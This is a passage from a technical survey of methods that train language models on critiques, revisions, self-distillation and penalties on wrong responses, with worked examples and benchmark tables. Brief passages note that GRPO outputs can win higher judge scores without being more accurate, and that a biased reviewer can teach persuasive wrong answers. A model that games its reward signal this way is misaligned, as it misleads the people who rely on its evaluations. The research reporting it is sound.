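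The algorithm takes two shortcuts that weaken this link. Scheurer and colleagues can't compute how likely the procedure is to produce each revision, so they treat these probabilities as equal, whereas an exact method would weight each revision to correct for them. They also keep only the best revision, whereas sampling from the posterior would include other good ones in proportion to their probability. In the example, conditioning on the label "good" gave A 57% and B 43%, but ILF with perfect selection from five revisions gives A 99%.

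### Reinforcement learning on revisions

ILF discards revisions that are still wrong. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use them too. Their method also samples a first response $y_0$, obtains a critique and samples a revision $y_1$, but then updates the model's first-attempt behaviour in the direction

$$\big(r(x, y_1) - \bar r_0\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x),$$

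where $\bar r_0$ is the average reward of the *first* attempts. In the example, $\bar r_0$ is 0.35, so a revision that gives A has a weight of +0.65, and one that repeats C has a weight of −0.35. If the baseline were the average reward of the revisions, as in ordinary GRPO, the update would vanish whenever every revision was right, even if every first attempt had been wrong.

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques. All the scores below are for first attempts without feedback:

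| Task | GRPO | GRPO on both attempts | Training on revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest path | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| Binary matrix | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| MATH500, after training on DeepMath | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |

"GRPO on both attempts" rewards the model for its first answer and for its revision after feedback. This barely changed first answers, except on the binary matrix task, so a model can get better at using feedback without giving much better first answers. Training only on correct revisions, as ILF does, also did worse than Song and colleagues' method in both settings where they compared the two.

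They also replaced each critique with a sentence that stated only whether the answer was correct, and their method did clearly worse on both the logic puzzle and mathematics. This is better evidence that written feedback helps than the method's lead over GRPO, because only the content of the comment changes. However, the critiques came from a model about 30 times the size of the learner, so they may have transferred some of that model's ability along with information about the error.

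The last column is for a variant that adds a loss for predicting the critique, $-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)$, to reinforcement learning on both attempts. The model can still learn from this loss when every answer fails and the rewards are identical. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* includes a baseline trained only to predict critiques, which were brief comments from GPT-5-nano, and its average accuracy on mathematics fell from 27.0% to 9.1%. Song and colleagues also trained the model to answer, which probably prevented such a decline.

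### Asking for a response that would earn praise

A feedback-conditional policy, the method proposed in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, needs no revisions. It works like conditional SFT, with a whole comment in place of the quality label. A reviewer comments on each response, and the model trains to produce that response when the comment comes *before* the question. With a perfect fit,

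$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, y),$$

where $p(c \mid x,y)$ is the chance that the reviewer would write comment $c$ about response $y$. To use the model, the developer picks a favourable comment, such as "Correct and clear", and puts it in front of the user's question. The model then generates a response likely to earn it.

A second stage improves the model by training it on its own answers. The model receives a favourable comment, such as "correct and clear", and writes an answer to match. The reviewer then writes a new comment on that answer, and the model trains on the answer with the new comment in front. If the answer is wrong, the model learns to associate it with the reviewer's criticism instead of with "correct and clear".

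The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, with GPT-5-nano as the reviewer. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.0% to 28.8% after the first stage, less than the 30.4% from SFT on correct samples only. After the second stage it reached 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%. GRPO was trained on GPT-5-nano's scores, so the result doesn't show how the method compares with GRPO using an exact answer checker. The method also relied on scores more than its title suggests. The developers selected one correct and one incorrect response per question for the first stage, and they used numerical scores to decide which comments counted as favourable.

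The model learned to respond to the comment. On MATH500, it scored 68.5% when the prompt contained praise and 17.1% when it contained harsh criticism. When the comment mentioned unnecessary code, 74.3% of its responses contained code. Without this training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76–78% whichever comment the prompt told it to earn. The method's larger aim is for a model to combine what it learned from mixed comments, such as "correct but slow" and "fast but wrong", to produce a kind of response that was rare in the data. The tests don't show whether it can, because their comments came from the training pool.

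Vaguer feedback reduced the gain but didn't remove it. In a smaller configuration, accuracy was 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer and 32.8% with casual comments like those of ordinary users. Praise for conciseness created a feedback loop in which the model wrote shorter answers, the reviewer called them concise, and training on them made the next answers shorter still. Removing comments about length stopped the decline.

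A consistently mistaken reviewer would be a more serious problem. The formula uses the reviewer's probability of praising a response rather than its quality, so a model asked for a response that will be praised will give persuasive wrong answers if the reviewer tends to praise them. Some evidence suggested that this happened less than with GRPO, whose answers earned higher scores from GPT-5-nano without being more accurate.

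### The model as its own teacher

In both ILF and the feedback-conditional policy, the SFT loss treats a whole response as a target. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback to judge each token of a failed response separately. Their algorithm is called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO):

1. The model writes several responses to a question.
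2. A program tests each response and returns feedback $f$, such as an error message.
3. The same model reads the question together with the feedback and, if another response in the group succeeded, that response as a sample solution. It doesn't write a new answer. It only computes how probable each token of the original response, and each likely alternative, would now be.
4. Training moves the model's probabilities without the feedback towards its probabilities with the feedback.

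The model with the feedback is the teacher, and the model without it is the student. The loss adds up the KL divergence between them at every position, with the teacher's probabilities held fixed:

$$L_{\text{SDPO}} = \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

This amounts to a reinforcement learning update in which every possible token $v$ at every position has its own advantage:

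$$A_t(v) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, f, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Hübotter and colleagues illustrate this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model answers with `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The teacher and student agree on nearly all of the function but disagree where the code sets the end of the range. Suppose that after `n`, the student gives "+" a probability of 0.9 and a closing bracket 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The advantages are then −1.50 for "+" and +2.08 for the bracket, while tokens on which the two agree have an advantage of zero. GRPO would give every token of the failed response the same advantage.

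The function also shows how bad feedback can mislead training. The original answer was right if "from 1 to n" includes n, as it usually does. SDPO would still train the model to leave out n, because the teacher treats the comment as correct. If the feedback were only the word "wrong", the teacher would have little basis for changing any particular token, and the advantages would be small or arbitrary.

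To apply the method to the four responses, we treat each as a single token and use the probabilities from the table at the start of the section. The advantages are +1.10 for A, −1.61 for C, and zero for B and D, since the comment on C's minus sign is irrelevant to both. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities of A, B, C and D to 0.30, 0.31, 0.33 and 0.06, and the average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.49. The model only needs to have written C for this update, whereas a method that learns from scores alone would learn nothing from a group in which every response was C.

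### How much of the gain comes from the feedback?

On 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B scored 27.9% before training, 41.2% after GRPO and 48.8% after SDPO. SFT on the teacher's correct solutions, which is close to ILF, reached 42.7%. Training apparently used the same problems with half of their tests hidden, so these scores measure how well each method learns a given set of problems rather than its performance on new ones.

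Hübotter and colleagues then varied what the teacher saw:

| Shown to the teacher | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9% |
| A correct solution by the same model | 42.6% |
| Both | 48.3% |
| Both, and the failed response | 44.5% |

Error messages alone did no better than GRPO's pass-or-fail scores, although the GRPO run was slightly longer. The messages helped when combined with a correct solution. Putting the failed response in the teacher's prompt made the teacher more likely to repeat it and reduced the variety of the student's answers. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version that gave every token in a response the average of that response's advantages. It beat GRPO but did worse than full SDPO, so the separate signal for each token accounts for part of the gain.

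Error messages matter most when there is no correct solution to show. Hübotter and colleagues ran SDPO on single problems that Qwen3-8B solved in fewer than 3% of batches of 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2% of the time, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. The comparison covered only nine problems, each solved by at least one method. The teacher could rarely solve these problems itself, even with feedback, which suggests that a model can identify a bad step before it can write a good solution.

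Weaker models made worse teachers. SDPO's advantage over GRPO shrank as models got smaller, and on Qwen2.5-1.5B SDPO did worse than GRPO. The teacher also must not change too quickly. When it was a copy of the current student, training eventually collapsed, and the best accuracy was 36.1%. A teacher frozen as the starting model reached 48.8%, and one kept close to the starting model reached 50.6%.

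*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that SDPO never trains the teacher to interpret feedback, which probably explains why the method depends on model strength. For agents that act in an environment, *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) found only modest gains from giving feedback to the teacher. It proposes also training the model to predict the feedback, much as Song and colleagues do with critiques. But even strong models can gain little from feedback. In *Surprisal-Guided Selection* (2026), a 120-billion-parameter model wrote code for graphics processors and scored 26.3% with SDPO on execution feedback, compared with 30.4% when the teacher saw only the prompt. The programs already received detailed numerical scores, which may have made the feedback messages redundant.

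Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has used a more local form of self-distillation to train its Composer 2.5 model. Where the agent made a bad tool call or gave a confusing explanation, the developers inserted a short hint at that point and trained the model to respond without the hint as it would with it. They combined this with ordinary reinforcement learning, where the final reward does little to identify which of many steps went wrong.

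### Students that imitate knowledge they don't have

When a teacher has seen a hint or a solution, its answers show it, and the student may learn to write the same way. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), in which the teacher sees demonstrations or passages of text, reports that some students began answers with "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss largely stopped this. *IdeaAnchor* (2026) found that without precautions a model freely cited its hidden reference material, which made the outputs unusable as training data.

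A student can also copy the teacher's confidence. A teacher that is given the answer doesn't need words like "wait" or "maybe", so training makes them less likely in the student, which does need to check its work. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) reviews this problem in mathematical reasoning. In one experiment it cites, giving the teacher privileged information lowered reasoning models' accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms. In another, self-distillation on correct demonstrations raised Pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered Pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%, so the model succeeded more often on a single attempt but solved fewer problems when given 16 attempts.

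Hübotter and colleagues saw shorter reasoning as an advantage. On average, SDPO's responses were less than a third as long as GRPO's, and they repeated fewer calculations and were more accurate. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) suggests that the findings can be reconciled because expressions of doubt are mostly redundant on a narrow set of familiar tasks but matter more as the tasks grow more varied.

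One remedy is to show the teacher criticism of the student's own steps instead of a complete solution. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026), this beat showing the teacher the reference solution by 5.27 points and beat GRPO by 16.11. According to Robert and Qader, the reference solution changed the teacher's probabilities throughout the response, including at correct steps, while the critique changed them mainly where the reasoning failed. A capable model must write these critiques. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) gives its critic the correct solution but tells it to quote the faulty steps word for word from the student's attempt and never quote the solution. The critic reads the attempt first, to make copying from the solution less likely.

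*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) restricts the teacher's influence instead. A checker decides whether the tokens of a response should become more or less likely, and the teacher only adjusts by how much. If a response fails, training lowers a token's probability more when the teacher gives it a lower probability than the student does, but it doesn't directly raise the probability of the teacher's preferred alternatives. *CEPO* (2026), which builds on this approach, found that SDPO and a similar method left models below their untrained accuracy on four of five benchmarks. But the teacher's adjustment in *Self-Distilled RLVR* multiplies the GRPO advantage, which is zero when every response to a question fails, so in that case the model again learns nothing from the feedback.

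## Lowering the probability of wrong responses, and reusing what is sound in them

When a checker only marks a response as wrong, training can still use that response by making it less probable. This needs no written comment, quality label or better response to the same prompt, but it gives the model no information about what to write instead.

### One step against a wrong response

A penalty is an SFT step taken backwards. For a sampled wrong response $y$ and a step of size $\eta$, the logits change by

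$$\Delta z_y = -\eta\,(1-\pi_y), \qquad \Delta z_i = +\eta\,\pi_i \quad \text{for every other response } i.$$

In the four-response example, suppose the model samples the wrong answer C. With $\eta = 1$:

| Response | Reward | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.20 | +0.20 | 0.27 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.25 | +0.25 | 0.35 |
| C | 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.33 |
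| D | 0 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0.06 |

The average reward rises from 0.35 to 0.47, compared with 0.57 after one SFT step on A. Most of the probability removed from C goes to the responses that were already more likely. B gains more than A, although A is better, and even the nonsense response D gains a little.

### Why the penalty needs a limit

If training keeps penalising the same sample of C, the model improves at first and then gets worse:

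| Steps against C | A | B | C | D | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.62 |

After four steps C has almost disappeared, but the push on its logit is close to its maximum, because $1-\pi_C$ is close to 1. The remaining steps mainly move probability from A to B. If nonsense had been the second most likely response, it would have gained that probability instead.

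This happens because the loss for a penalised response is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which falls towards minus infinity as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore always reduce the loss by lowering the probability further, and going from 0.01 to 0.0001 reduces it as much as going from 1 to 0.01. Fresh sampling provides some protection, since a model that no longer writes a response produces no more samples of it to penalise. With a fixed dataset, training continues to penalise the response however unlikely it has become.

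Unlikelihood training, which researchers introduced in 2019 to stop models from repeating themselves, uses a loss with a lower bound:

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

This reaches zero when the unwanted tokens have no probability left. A third option is to penalise the probability itself instead of its logarithm, which also has a lower bound. The three losses push down on a token's logit by different amounts, depending on the token's probability $p$:

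| Probability of the token | Log-probability: $1-p$ | Unlikelihood: $p$ | Probability: $p(1-p)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Unlikelihood training has little effect on tokens to which the model assigns low probability and pushes hardest on those with high probability. In a wrong solution, many of the high-probability tokens are ordinary grammar or correct algebra, which may be why adding an unlikelihood term made SFT worse in the Chain of Hindsight experiments. Penalising the probability directly has little effect at either extreme and acts mostly on tokens with intermediate probability.

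### RIFT

Reward-informed fine-tuning (RIFT), which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proposed in *RIFT* as an extension of SFT, keeps the logarithm for good samples and drops it for bad ones:

$$L_{\text{RIFT}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[r \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}\big[r\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

The reward $r$ is positive for good samples and negative for bad ones, so the second term can't fall below $r$. Liu and colleagues used the approximation $\log u \approx u - 1$ because its slope is constant, although it is poor near 0 and accurate only near $u = 1$. For long responses, the penalty has to apply to single tokens or to an average over them to have any effect. If each of 300 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, and a penalty based on that would be practically zero.

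In the experiments, each model wrote eight solutions to each of 3,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, or 4,000 from a second collection, NuminaMath. Correct solutions received a reward of +1 and wrong ones −0.2. Average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks was:

| Model | Training problems | Before | Correct samples only | DPO | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 22.5% | 25.6% | 31.0% | 37.0% |
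| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 29.0% | 45.8% | 40.7% | 48.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 29.5% | 42.4% | 41.6% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 22.5% | 35.9% | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 29.0% | 45.4% | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NuminaMath | 29.5% | 39.0% | 41.6% | 42.9% |

RIFT did best in every row, and it used about half as much memory as DPO because it needs no reference model. Its lead over training on correct samples tended to be larger where more problems had both right and wrong solutions among the eight.

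The comparison is seriously flawed, though, because training on correct samples used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, five times RIFT's. A high learning rate can damage a model that already works well, so RIFT's lower rate may explain part of its lead. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length, training on correct samples lowered average accuracy from 43.0% to 37.9%, while RIFT raised it only to 44.0%. Changing the negative reward from −0.2 to −0.5 or −0.8 made little difference, but that test didn't include a reward of zero, which would have shown how much the wrong samples contribute at RIFT's learning rate.

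The largest gain in the paper, 19.1 points on Pass@8 for the smallest model, is probably an error. The baseline's seven Pass@8 scores in that comparison are identical to Qwen3-1.7B's average accuracy scores.

### Training on only correct or only wrong samples

RIFT's results don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the correct samples. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested each alone. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, drawing eight new solutions per problem in each round. One run updated the model only on correct solutions, another only on wrong ones. Unlike RIFT, both runs kept sampling from the current model. The results, in per cent, were:

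| Training | MATH Pass@1 | MATH Pass@256 | AIME 2025 Pass@1 | AIME 2025 Pass@256 | AMC23 Pass@1 | AMC23 Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
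| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

The run on wrong solutions never directly raised the probability of a correct one, yet it improved Pass@1 on MATH by 12.5 points, nearly as much as PPO and GRPO did. It also preserved the untrained model's Pass@256. The run on correct solutions improved Pass@1 too, but the resulting model solved fewer MATH problems than the untrained model when given four or more attempts per problem. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems and AMC23 has 40, so the gaps on those tests are often only one or two problems.

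Entropy on held-out problems also dropped quickly when the model trained on correct solutions and stayed close to its original level when it trained on wrong ones. With PPO and GRPO, entropy was between the two, and it recovered slightly late in PPO's run. When trained on correct solutions, the model also got all eight samples right on more problems, so it was becoming consistent on the training set while its solutions became less varied.

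With unlimited samples, the two runs would make identical updates, because the probabilities of a correct and a wrong response add up to 1. The differences between the runs must come from practical details, such as training on only eight samples per problem and making several updates on each batch.

Suppose that A and B are both correct and the model gives each half the time. If the next sample is A, an SFT step of size 1 raises A's probability to 0.73. The sample after that is then more likely to be A too, and after enough rounds the model may write only A. Training on wrong responses makes no update here, because there are none to penalise. Zhu and colleagues give this as one reason the penalty preserves variety.

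Another reason they give is that the penalty preserves what the model already knows. They analyse a loss on the probability itself, which has little effect on tokens the model is nearly certain of, such as those required by grammar. An entropy bonus, the usual way to keep outputs varied, does not preserve the model's preferences in this way. In the four-response example, it would raise the logit of nonsense D by 0.092, slightly more than A's 0.089, only because D is rare.

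### Qwen3-4B and the weighted combination

Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B, which can answer either directly or after reasoning at length. They trained its direct mode to test which methods would bring out an ability the model was known to have. Its reasoning mode has a Pass@1 of 94.5% on MATH. Training the direct mode to make wrong samples less likely brought its Pass@1 to 94.0%, and GRPO brought it to 93.9%. Training to make correct samples more likely did not improve the direct mode and clearly lowered its Pass@k on MATH and AMC23. They conclude that reinforcing correct samples strengthened the model's dominant way of answering and suppressed a better one.

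Their weighted method gives correct samples a reward of +0.1 and wrong ones −1. It equalled or beat every other method on MATH up to Pass@64, and did best on AIME 2025 at every $k$ above 1. RIFT instead gives the larger weight to correct samples, with rewards of +1 for correct solutions and −0.2 for wrong ones. The loss functions differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but a weaker penalty makes sense for RIFT because it passes three times over a fixed set of samples. A strong penalty would keep acting on errors that the model may have stopped making.

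Even with new samples, performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates on wrong samples alone. The weighted version didn't have this problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the penalty alone as a warm-up before ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Why the starting model matters

Penalizing wrong responses can only move probability to other responses the model might already write. Before training on wrong samples, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 96.9% of MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts (Pass@256). The training made correct solutions more frequent, but Pass@256 stayed at 96.9%.

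A weaker model gives good responses less probability to begin with. Suppose it gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.01, 0.04, 0.50 and 0.45. One step against C raises D to 0.67 and slightly lowers both A and B. The average reward falls from 0.034 to 0.033. Later samples of D would lead to penalties on D too, but a real model can produce an enormous number of wrong responses, and eight samples reveal very few of them. Filtering wouldn't help much either, since only one sample in twenty is worth keeping. This model needs demonstrations from a better source.

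The evidence for this dependence is indirect. Both models in the experiment are from the Qwen family, which is known for strong mathematical reasoning, and Zhu and colleagues leave other families to future work. They recommend the weighted method for models that already have a strong prior.

### Fine-tuning on wrong solutions

Some researchers have instead trained models to imitate wrong solutions, then used those same models to answer questions. Likra's negative head also learned from wrong answers by ordinary SFT, but only so that its scores could be subtracted.

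In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on long solutions from DeepSeek-R1. One training set had 19,000 solutions with correct final answers, and the other had 19,000 solutions to the same prompts with incorrect final answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.0% | 13.3% |
| Trained on correct solutions | 52.8% | 39.4% |
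| Trained on incorrect solutions | 41.7% | 34.0% |

Training on the incorrect solutions produced about three quarters of the improvement that training on the correct ones did. The first row is only a rough reference, because training started from the base model rather than the Instruct version. Even so, a gain this large means most of what the model learned didn't depend on the final answer being right. It learned to work through a problem at length, check its steps and try another approach.

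In one of their examples, the problem is to add the multiples of 7 between 100 and 200. The solution correctly finds 14 terms, from 105 to 196, but then adds 105 and 196 to get 299 instead of 301, and so gets a total of 2,093. Later it adds the terms one by one and gets the correct total, 2,107. It notes the conflict but doesn't identify the error, and gives 2,093 as the answer. A checker gives the whole solution a 0, though the solution contains a sound method, a correct calculation and an attempt at verification.

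### Do wrong solutions generalise better?

*Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reported that wrong solutions can even be better training data than correct ones for tasks outside the training subject. They collected about 7,200 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-8B, half labelled correct and half wrong, and trained five models on each half. The general benchmarks below, MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BBH, test knowledge and reasoning in many subjects.

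| Model | Test | Before | Trained on correct | Trained on wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 41.0% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 44.5% | 51.4% | 66.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Mathematics | 39.7% | 72.0% | 74.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 55.6% | 71.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 1.1% | 19.7% | 20.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 23.1% | 36.7% | 51.1% |

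Across all five models, training on wrong solutions gave scores that were an average of 12 points higher on the general benchmarks and less than one point lower on mathematics than training on correct ones. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of wrong solutions, which go wrong in many ways, whereas correct ones follow a few similar patterns that a model soon memorizes. The training loss fell more slowly on the wrong solutions, and the resulting models had higher entropy and used words such as "wait" and "maybe" more often.

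But most of the "wrong" mathematics solutions may not have been wrong. When Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the 3,660 errors, it attributed 2,599 to the evaluation system, meaning the reference answer was incorrect or the program had misread a correct answer. It classified only 195 as logical errors and 27 as calculation errors. Much of the experiment therefore compared two sets of valid solutions that differed in some other way.

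They ran the same test with solutions to MMLU questions, where the classifier attributed only 23% of the supposed errors to the evaluation system and labeled 4,116 as logical errors. The benefit of wrong solutions was much smaller in this test, where more of the errors were real. Wrong solutions led by only 2.0 points on mathematics and 1.4 on other reasoning tests outside the training subject, and the two largest models showed almost no advantage.

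Answer format could explain part of the large effect. Before training, Llama-3.1-8B scored 66.5% on MMLU but 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, far below random guessing, so the scores depend on more than knowledge. If the program rejected a solution because it couldn't read the answer, that answer was probably written in an unusual form. Training on many such solutions might stop a model from treating every question as if it needed a numerical answer. Tian and colleagues also don't say that they matched the two sets by question, as Yang and colleagues did.

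*On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) gives evidence against the idea that exploratory reasoning is what helps. It compares SFT on solutions from two strong models: DeepSeek-R1-0528, which often branches into alternative approaches, and gpt-oss-120b, which reasons more directly towards an answer. Training on DeepSeek's solutions gave a lower loss but worse results on reasoning benchmarks, and removing the solutions that branched most often raised the average score by 3.6%. Both papers found that a quickly falling loss can accompany poor generalisation, but their results conflict on whether training on exploratory solutions helps.

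Tian and colleagues also proposed a method, GLOW, that trains on all the solutions and gives more weight to those whose loss is falling slowly. For Qwen2.5-7B, the mathematics average was 52.7% with ordinary SFT on the mixture and 55.2% with GLOW, and the general average rose from 65.6% to 67.3%. GLOW doesn't use the correctness labels, so strictly speaking it has no negative signal.

### Why imitation and penalties can both help

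A model can improve both when training makes wrong solutions more probable and when it makes them less probable. These results are compatible because the label "wrong" applies to a whole solution, while the loss adds up over its tokens. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a model reading a graph of distance against time takes each unit on the vertical axis to be 40 miles instead of 20, so it calculates an average speed of 64 miles per hour instead of 32. Everything else, from the number of hours to the division, is right, so SFT on this solution teaches many sound steps along with the one misreading.

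A penalty on a wrong solution does less harm to its sound steps than one might expect. If the model gives a token a probability close to 1, a penalty on the token's log-probability hardly changes that probability. The penalty has a larger effect where the model gave several tokens substantial probability, and the error may well be at one of those points.

Which approach works better depends on what the model can already do. Yang et al. and Tian et al. started from base models that had much to learn about long reasoning, so the models could benefit from sound steps even in responses that ended with a wrong answer. A model that already writes such steps has less to gain from these responses and can still learn their errors.

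Di and colleagues, who studied near misses in written solutions, report results consistent with this. As a baseline, they took three models already trained with reinforcement learning and fine-tuned them on wrong solutions. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points. On two tests outside mathematics, the average rose for two of the models and fell for the third. The losses in mathematics were larger than those in *Learning from Mistakes*, and the gains elsewhere were much smaller.

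### Finding the step that went wrong

If most of a wrong solution is sound, training should penalise only the part that isn't. Before the experiments above, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024), in *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, had warned that plain SFT on wrong solutions would teach a model to make more errors. They proposed to locate the damage by sampling. Stop a solution after step $i$, let a model finish it many times, and record the share of attempts that end correctly. Call this share $Q_i$. The advantage of step $i$ is the change it makes:

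$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}.$$

Suppose that response C has four steps and drops a minus sign in the third. If the model solves the problem 45% of the time from the start, the figures might be:

| Point in the solution | Chance of a correct answer | Advantage of the step |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.45 | – |
| Step 1: chooses the right equation | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| Step 2: expands it correctly | 0.60 | +0.05 |
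| Step 3: drops the minus sign | 0 | −0.60 |
| Step 4: calculates the answer | 0 | 0 |

The four advantages sum to −0.45, which equals the reward of 0 minus the average reward of 0.45. Methods that score only the final answer assign that −0.45 to every token. Step-level credit divides it among the steps, so the first two steps become more probable and only the third becomes less probable. A mistake that the model usually recovers from would get a small penalty.

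Setlur and colleagues put this into practice with DPO. Write $\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for how far training has raised the log-probability of response $y$ above its value in the reference copy. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l)]\big).$$

If both responses begin with the same steps, those steps contribute equally to the two terms and cancel out, so only the choice at the point where they diverge affects the loss. Setlur and colleagues prove that, with pairs drawn in a particular way, this gives the same optimal policy as reinforcement learning weighted by step advantages.

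Their main experiments used a simpler version. They sampled eight wrong solutions per problem, cut each one off at the first step with the lowest chance of success, and paired the remaining text with a complete correct solution. The rejected text still includes the sound steps before the error, so those steps don't cancel completely, but training doesn't penalize anything after the error.

GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the problems and solutions in the starting dataset. Training on the model's own correct solutions worked as well as doubling that dataset, and adding the shortened wrong solutions worked as well as making it eight times larger. Standard DPO, which used complete wrong solutions, did not improve on SFT.

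The error rate fell slowly as the dataset size $D$ grew, roughly in proportion to $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH. By those trends, eight times as much data removes only about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and 10% on MATH. The method also needs many extra completions to estimate the chance of success at each step.

Correct solutions can contain bad steps too. Setlur and colleagues inserted misleading steps into solutions that still reached the right answer. A model trained on these solutions performed worse than the model that had generated them, and it often produced more misleading steps. A complete version of their algorithm also looks for the weakest steps in correct solutions.

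### Choosing more convincing errors

Di and colleagues made the errors more convincing instead of locating the bad step. The model that writes the wrong responses gets the highest reward when its answer is wrong but a reward model and a second judge rate its reasoning highly. Broken formatting gets a reward of −1, so the model can't be rewarded for simply leaving out the answer.

The generated wrong solutions were convincing, as measured by the reward model. In one example, the generated solution scored 3.34, the correct one 3.21 and an ordinary wrong one −3.13. According to an automated classifier, the generated solutions mostly misused a fact, theorem or definition, whereas the ordinary wrong ones mostly contained faulty logic.

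These near misses helped more when the model being trained had not already been through reinforcement learning. Using them as rejected responses for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct raised the average on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.3% to 34.5%, and on two tests outside mathematics from 57.9% to 61.8%. When the reward no longer required a wrong answer, the mathematics average fell to 27.0%, presumably because some of the responses DPO used as rejected were correct. The two tests outside mathematics were multiple-choice, a format in which near misses had also worked for Likra.

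### Reducing the penalty on sound steps

Yang and colleagues kept ordinary wrong solutions and reduced the penalty on their sound parts. They split each one into steps and had two judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a smaller model trained to score mathematical steps, decide which were correct. A step that merely continues from an earlier error counts as wrong. One that fixes the error or starts a new approach counts as correct. For a solution with reward $r_i$, in a group with average reward $\bar r$, each token has the weight

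$$\beta\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

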